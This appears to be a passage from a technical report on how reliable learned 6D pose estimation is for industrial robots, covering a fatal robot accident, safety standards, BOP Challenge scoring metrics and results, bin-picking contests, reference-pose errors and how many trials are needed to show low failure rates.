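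A fatal accident in November 2023 shows that recognising objects correctly is not enough either. At a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, a robot that loaded boxes onto pallets pressed a man against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and was checking the machine. Police told the Associated Press that the robot had not mistaken him for a box, contrary to early reports. They said video showed him approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. They had not yet established whether the machine had a technical defect or whether human error had contributed.

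If the police account is right, the sensor may have correctly detected a real box, in which case an uncertainty estimate for the box would have given no warning. Preventing such an accident requires a separate safety function that keeps the arm still while someone is within its reach.

A learned estimate is easiest to justify when it can only make the robot more cautious. For example, it could slow the arm when a person's position is uncertain, while a certified scanner can still stop the arm even if the estimate is wrong. However, this arrangement cannot reduce the distance the scanner requires, so it loses the main productivity gain expected from learned tracking.

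Standards for AI in safety functions are less settled than those for scanners. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include them.

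In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before delivery.

The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight for AI safety components in products that need an independent assessment. As adopted in 2024, it applied these duties from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Neither law, as adopted, sets a maximum failure rate or prescribes a method for estimating uncertainty.

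## Why does a high benchmark score not make a dependable robot?

Safety standards limit how often a machine may fail dangerously per hour of use. The BOP Challenge, the main contest for pose estimators, ranks them by average accuracy over a fixed set of images. A high score means many poses are roughly right. A factory also needs to know how wrong the other poses are, whether the robot can recognise those errors, and how many grasps succeed.

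### How the BOP Challenge scores a pose

In the contest's original task, 6D localization, a method receives an image and a list of the objects in it, and returns a pose for each one. Nguyen and colleagues describe three measures of error:

- The maximum surface distance (MSSD) is the maximum point distance defined earlier, after allowing for the object's symmetries.
- The maximum projection distance (MSPD) is the same comparison in the image, in pixels. Errors along the line of sight have little effect on it.
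- The visible surface discrepancy (VSD) compares only the surfaces that the camera can see. It therefore accepts any angle that keeps a mug's hidden handle out of sight.

A pose counts as correct if its error is below a threshold. Different tasks need different thresholds, so the organisers use many. In the 2020 round, the thresholds for maximum surface distance run from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter in steps of 5%. Recall is the share of objects with a correct pose. The final score, average recall (AR), is the mean recall over all the thresholds, the three measures and seven datasets.

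For an object 200 mm across, these thresholds range from 10 to 100 mm. A pose with a 9 mm error passes all ten, and one with a 55 mm error still passes five. Errors of 101 mm and one metre both score zero. Two estimators can therefore get the same score on this measure and be very different to work with.

| Errors | Recall averaged over thresholds | Poses within 15 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25 mm | 80% | 0% |
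| 9 mm in 80% of cases, 1 m in the rest | 80% | 80% |

With 15 mm of clearance around the part, the first estimator is useless. The second usually works, but it sends the arm a metre off course in one pick out of five.

The 2024 round added a harder task, 6D detection, in which the method gets no list of the objects present. The task is scored by average precision (AP). For each object, the scoring program sorts the method's poses by confidence and goes down the list, tracking the share of poses so far that are correct and the share of objects the method has found. Kalra, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *3D-Object Perception Transformer (3PT)*, prefer AP because average recall ignores poses for objects that are not there.

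AP also depends on the order of the confidence scores. If the images contain ten brackets and a method returns ten poses, eight of them correct, AP is about 0.80 when the two wrong poses have the lowest confidence and 0.64 when they have the highest. Recall is 80% either way. Because only the order of the scores matters, AP does not measure calibration. A method that reports 99.9% confidence for its best pose and 99.8% for its worst would get the same AP if it reported 90% and 10% instead.

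Nguyen and colleagues found that the two tasks rank methods similarly, with some exceptions. Adding a depth-based alignment step to the combination of GigaPose and GenFlow raised AR from 60.5 to 68.6 but lowered AP from 57.5 to 41.4. Refining the poses from Co-op, with the same detections, raised AR from 72.1 to 75.2 but lowered AP from 66.3 to 64.4, which the organisers call surprising. Poorly ordered confidence scores or extra poses could explain both cases, since recall penalises neither.

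### The rounds from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, methods for objects absent from the training data almost caught up with methods trained on the test objects.

| Method | Objects | AR | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenFlow (best in 2023) | New | 67.4 | 34.6 s |
| FreeZeV2.1 (best in 2024) | New | 82.1 | 24.9 s |
| Co-op | New | 75.9 | 0.8 s |
| GPose2023 (best in 2023) | Familiar | 85.6 | 2.7 s |

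A high benchmark score can be an average of very different results. FreeZeV2.1 scored 97.6 on a dataset of three household objects, 74.2 on a dataset of metal parts and 69.7 on a dataset of objects piled in bins.

BOP (2025) added three datasets of industrial parts to the contest and let methods combine images from several cameras. The table shows the AP scores for new objects on BOP's leaderboard as of March 2026.

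| Method | Cameras | AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3PT | Several | 0.881 | 30.5 s |
| FRTPose-WAPR.v2 | Several | 0.834 | 161.5 s |
| FRTPose-WAPR.v2 | One | 0.714 | 89.5 s |
| FRTPose-WAPR.v2, fast version | One | 0.610 | 1.0 s |
| FoundationPose | One | 0.495 | 21.8 s |

The top entry, a version of 3PT, arrived in November 2025, after the October deadline. The version that met the deadline scored 0.850 but took more than eight minutes per image. 3PT comes from the robotics company Intrinsic, which also helped organise the contest and supplied one of the three datasets. The top entry led on all three, scoring 0.984 on Intrinsic's dataset and 0.816 and 0.844 on the other two.

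The task for the 2026 round changed to finding objects in 3D from descriptions such as "the tool for watering plants" (R6D, 2026). Before the contest, the best general vision-language model reached an average precision of only 2.6% on this task.

None of these rounds includes a score for calibration or coverage. The 2025 awards were for accuracy, speed and public code, and the plans for 2026 include no score for uncertainty. An estimator that assigns low confidence to its wrong estimates can benefit only through AP, which ranks estimates by confidence.

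### A contest with a real gripper

The 2025 Perception Challenge for Bin-Picking tested grasping as well as pose estimation. *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two entries. The entries first competed on images of ten new industrial parts, then controlled a real robot that had to pick up the same parts. The image score was average precision (AP) based on maximum surface distance, with thresholds from 2 to 20 mm.

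| Entry | Image score | Rank with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAM6D-industrial | 0.31 | 1st |
| Another team's entry | 0.32 | 2nd |
| FDP-industrial | 0.54 | 3rd |

Huang and colleagues entered SAM6D-industrial, which combines several camera views, and FDP-industrial, which runs FoundationPose on a single view. They attribute the reversal in ranking between the image score and the robot test to the number of parts each entry detected. Grasping required less precise poses than a good image score did, but the robot could not pick up a part the software had not detected. The organisers published only the ranking, so the success rates may have been close.

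The choice of error measure also matters. On images from the first phase, an estimator trained on the parts scored 0.811 on the pixel measure, not far below FDP-industrial's 0.886. On the contest's millimetre measure, it scored 0.309, while FDP-industrial scored 0.581. Errors in distance probably account for much of this.

### Industrial parts are harder

In the 2024 report, FoundationPose scored lower on industrial objects than on household ones. Its AR was 88.9 on the household objects of YCB-V, 64.6 on the electrical parts of T-LESS and 58.0 on the metal parts of ITODD. Plain metal and plastic have few distinctive points to match. On polished metal, the brightest spots are reflections, which move across the surface when the part or the camera moves. Near-symmetry also makes pose harder to estimate, as with the injection-device parts described earlier.

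In *IndustryShapes*, Sapoutzoglou, Vaggelis and colleagues (2026) recorded five tools and components on a real assembly line, then recorded the same objects in an office with a different depth camera. They trained ZebraPose on the objects and gave FoundationPose only the objects' 3D models. The table shows AR on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Object | ZebraPose, assembly line | FoundationPose, assembly line | FoundationPose, office |
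|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tool) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 2 (component) | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 (tool) | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 4 (component) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 5 (thin, reflective component) | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

FoundationPose's overall scores in the two places are almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.69. But in the office it scores much higher on the reflective part and much lower on the second tool. An engineer who chose an estimator by its overall score in one place could badly misjudge its performance on a particular part in another.

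In *CHIP*, Nardon, Mujika Agirre and colleagues (2025) used a robot arm to move seven kinds of wooden chair in front of three depth cameras. The chairs were 1 to 1.2 m across and 1.5 to 6 m from the cameras. The table gives the average errors of the best method they tested, in recordings where no people or other chairs blocked the view.

| Camera | With an automatic outline | With the true outline |
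|---|---|---|
| Passive stereo | 75°, 494 mm | 27°, 54 mm |
| Active stereo | 97°, 693 mm | 61°, 107 mm |
| Lidar | 50°, 204 mm | 38°, 100 mm |

The method is a version of FreeZe, the family of methods that won the contest in 2024. Nardon and colleagues rebuilt it because its code was not public and left out the part that analyses the colour image, so the contest version might do better. A few very large errors may also dominate these averages.

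Even so, a correct outline cut the position error with passive stereo by a factor of nine. It also made passive stereo the most accurate camera, whereas lidar gave the smallest errors with automatic outlines. When people or a second chair came into view, the lidar's position error with automatic outlines rose from 204 to 741 mm, partly because the software sometimes outlined the wrong chair.

Synthetic training images are another possible weakness. Huang and colleagues trained a general estimator further on synthetic images of the contest's parts, and its AP fell from 0.768 to 0.745. They attribute the drop to the difference between synthetic and real images in industrial settings. But 3PT learned from synthetic images alone, 900,000 of them, made from more than 100,000 3D models. Synthetic images can evidently work well if they are varied and realistic enough, but a small set made for one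 part may not be varied or realistic enough.

### The reference poses are wrong too

All these scores compare an estimated pose with a measured reference pose. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues used printed markers to measure the reference poses where they could. Elsewhere, they matched points on the 3D model to the images by hand and used software to track those points from frame to frame. To check the reference poses, they compared the depth each one implies with the depth the camera measured. They report differences of less than 12 mm on the assembly line and about 5 mm in the office.

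The office figure is probably too favourable. It matches the standard deviation of the differences, 5.2 mm, but their average size was 10.2 mm. Together, these values imply a constant offset of about 9 mm or more, which could come from the camera, the 3D models or the reference poses. The objects have an average diameter of 254 mm, so the strictest BOP threshold is about 13 mm, and a 9 mm offset is most of that allowance.

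Errors in the reference poses also make progress harder to see. If they have a standard deviation of 5 mm, an estimator with a true error of 3 mm (also a standard deviation) will appear to have an error of √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 mm, while a perfect estimator will appear to have an error of 5 mm. The benchmark would hardly distinguish the two, although a 3 mm error can determine whether a part fits into its hole.

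A robot arm can supply better reference poses because the position of its gripper is known. For CHIP, Nardon and colleagues calculated each chair's pose from the arm's joint angles, the camera's calibration and a measurement of how the chair sat on the gripper. Small angular errors still matter for objects this large. If a chair is tilted by 0.5° on the gripper, the parts of it a metre away are about 9 mm out of place.

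The bin-picking contest scored pose estimates without measuring how the part sat on the gripper. The organisers fixed the part to the gripper, moved the arm to many positions and took a picture at each. Because the part could not move relative to the gripper, every pose estimate should imply the same position on the gripper. The organisers treated the average of these implied positions as the truth and scored each estimate by how far it was from that average.

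This method cannot detect constant errors, because averaging more pictures removes only random ones. If an estimator always places a part 5 mm too far towards one end, the average is off by the same 5 mm, so the error does not appear in the score. The method also relies on an accurate calibration of the camera to the arm.

### How many trials does it take?

A robot that makes 10,000 picks a day and succeeds 99% of the time fails 100 times a day. Many of these failures do little harm if the robot detects that its gripper is empty and tries again. If each new attempt also has a 99% chance of success, the robot will fail twice on about one part a day. But if 30 of the 100 failures have a lasting cause, such as a reflection that stays until the part moves, it will fail twice on about 31 parts.

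A short test cannot show a low failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Hagelskjær's insertion test with the empty tray succeeded in all forty trials, but the true failure rate could still be about 7%, which would mean about 700 failures a day at 10,000 picks a day. The next table gives the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a given limit.

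| Limit | Failures a day at the limit | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The robot arm in Hietanen and colleagues' tolerance tests made about 1,100 attempts a day. At that pace, 3,000 trials take three days and 30,000 take four weeks.

Comparing two systems takes even more trials. An engineer needs about 4,700 picks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Most of the robot experiments described so far used between 20 and 200 trials per method, which is enough to reveal large differences but not improvements of this size.

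These figures assume that the trials are independent. Picks from the same bin under the same lamp tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information. If ρ is the correlation between two picks in the same group, and each group has m picks, then

equivalent number of independent picks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test of 1,000 picks, 100 from each of ten bins, gives about as much information as 92 independent picks if outcomes within a bin have a correlation of just 0.1. Benchmarks have the same weakness. The 1,445 poses that the BOP Challenge scores on LM-O come from 200 images of a single scene.

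The figures also hold only if conditions stay the same. A camera mount can work loose, dust can settle on a lens, and a supplier can change a coating. At 10,000 picks a day, a rise in ordinary failures from 1% to 2% would be obvious within a day. But if collisions rose from one to two per 100,000 picks, there would be two in ten days instead of one. That could easily be chance, so the rise might take months to notice. For rare and serious failures, an engineer therefore has to watch for early signs, such as slowly growing pose uncertainties.

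### Evidence from commercial robots

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), a paper from Amazon, describes robot arms that take single packages from a pile. A model trained on more than 394,000 real picks predicts how likely each possible pick is to succeed, and the robot tries the most promising one first. The robots handled more than 200 million packages during the evaluation, with a peak of 5 million a day. At that peak, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 5,000 failures a day.

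The Amazon model predicts whether a pick will succeed without using a 6D pose. This suits packages, which come in many shapes and only have to be lifted and put down. A robot still needs a pose to insert a part in a set orientation.

The industrial evidence for pose estimators is on a smaller scale. Kalra and colleagues consider 3PT reliable enough for practical bin picking and precise insertion. They report more than 100 successful attempts on real robots, including picking sheet-metal parts from clutter and inserting computer memory modules. Even if none failed, 100 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Huang and colleagues consider their own contest entries neither accurate nor fast enough for real industrial use, although one of them won the robot stage of its contest.

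### Would better hardware prevent more failures?

A factory that wants fewer failures could start with more cameras, a gripper that tolerates more error or a better pose estimator, rather than with uncertainty estimates. These changes can bring large gains.

Adding cameras raised the AP of FRTPose-WAPR.v2 from 0.714 to 0.834 on the industrial datasets. Most of the gain came from Intrinsic's dataset, where AP rose from 0.608 to 0.926. AP did not change on one of the other two datasets. Depth data raised Co-op's AR on the classic datasets from 68.2 to 77.1.

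The gripper can matter as much. In simulations by Joyce and colleagues using GDRNPP's poses, switching to an underactuated hand raised success on the YCB-V objects by 20 percentage points. In simulations by Sarowar and Kim, choosing grasps that allow for pose uncertainty raised success by only four or five points, although the two studies used different estimators and grasps.

Force feedback produced an even larger improvement, 41 points, in the assembly tests by Hausdörfer and colleagues. Their trained controller also roughly halved the largest forces on the parts. Once the parts touch, the controller corrects any remaining pose error, so the robot does not need a warning about it.

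Hausdörfer and colleagues' system depends on knowing how large pose errors can be. They first ran the pose estimator 100 times, which took about an hour, and used the spread of the results to decide how large an area the controller had to learn. In simulation, the controller needed 400 practice runs when the pose was uncertain by 6 mm and 700 when it was uncertain by 12 mm. One measurement of the typical error was enough to set this area, without a separate estimate for each image. A pose error of 50 mm would still be a problem, because the controller would start outside the area it had learned.

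Better hardware and better warnings can also work together. In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 picks would fail, and each failure loses a minute. A new camera halves the failures. A detector catches 80% of failures but also raises false alarms on 10% of good picks, and a two-second recheck resolves every alarm.

| | Failed grasps | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
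| Neither | 300 | 0 | – | 300 min |
| New camera | 150 | 0 | – | 150 min |
| Detector | 60 | 1,210 | 20% | 100 min |
| Both | 30 | 1,105 | 11% | 67 min |

The detector saves more time than the new camera here only because a second look is so quick. If a person had to spend 20 seconds on each alarm instead, the detector alone would lose 463 minutes, far more than would be lost without a detector. The new camera would still save 150 minutes.
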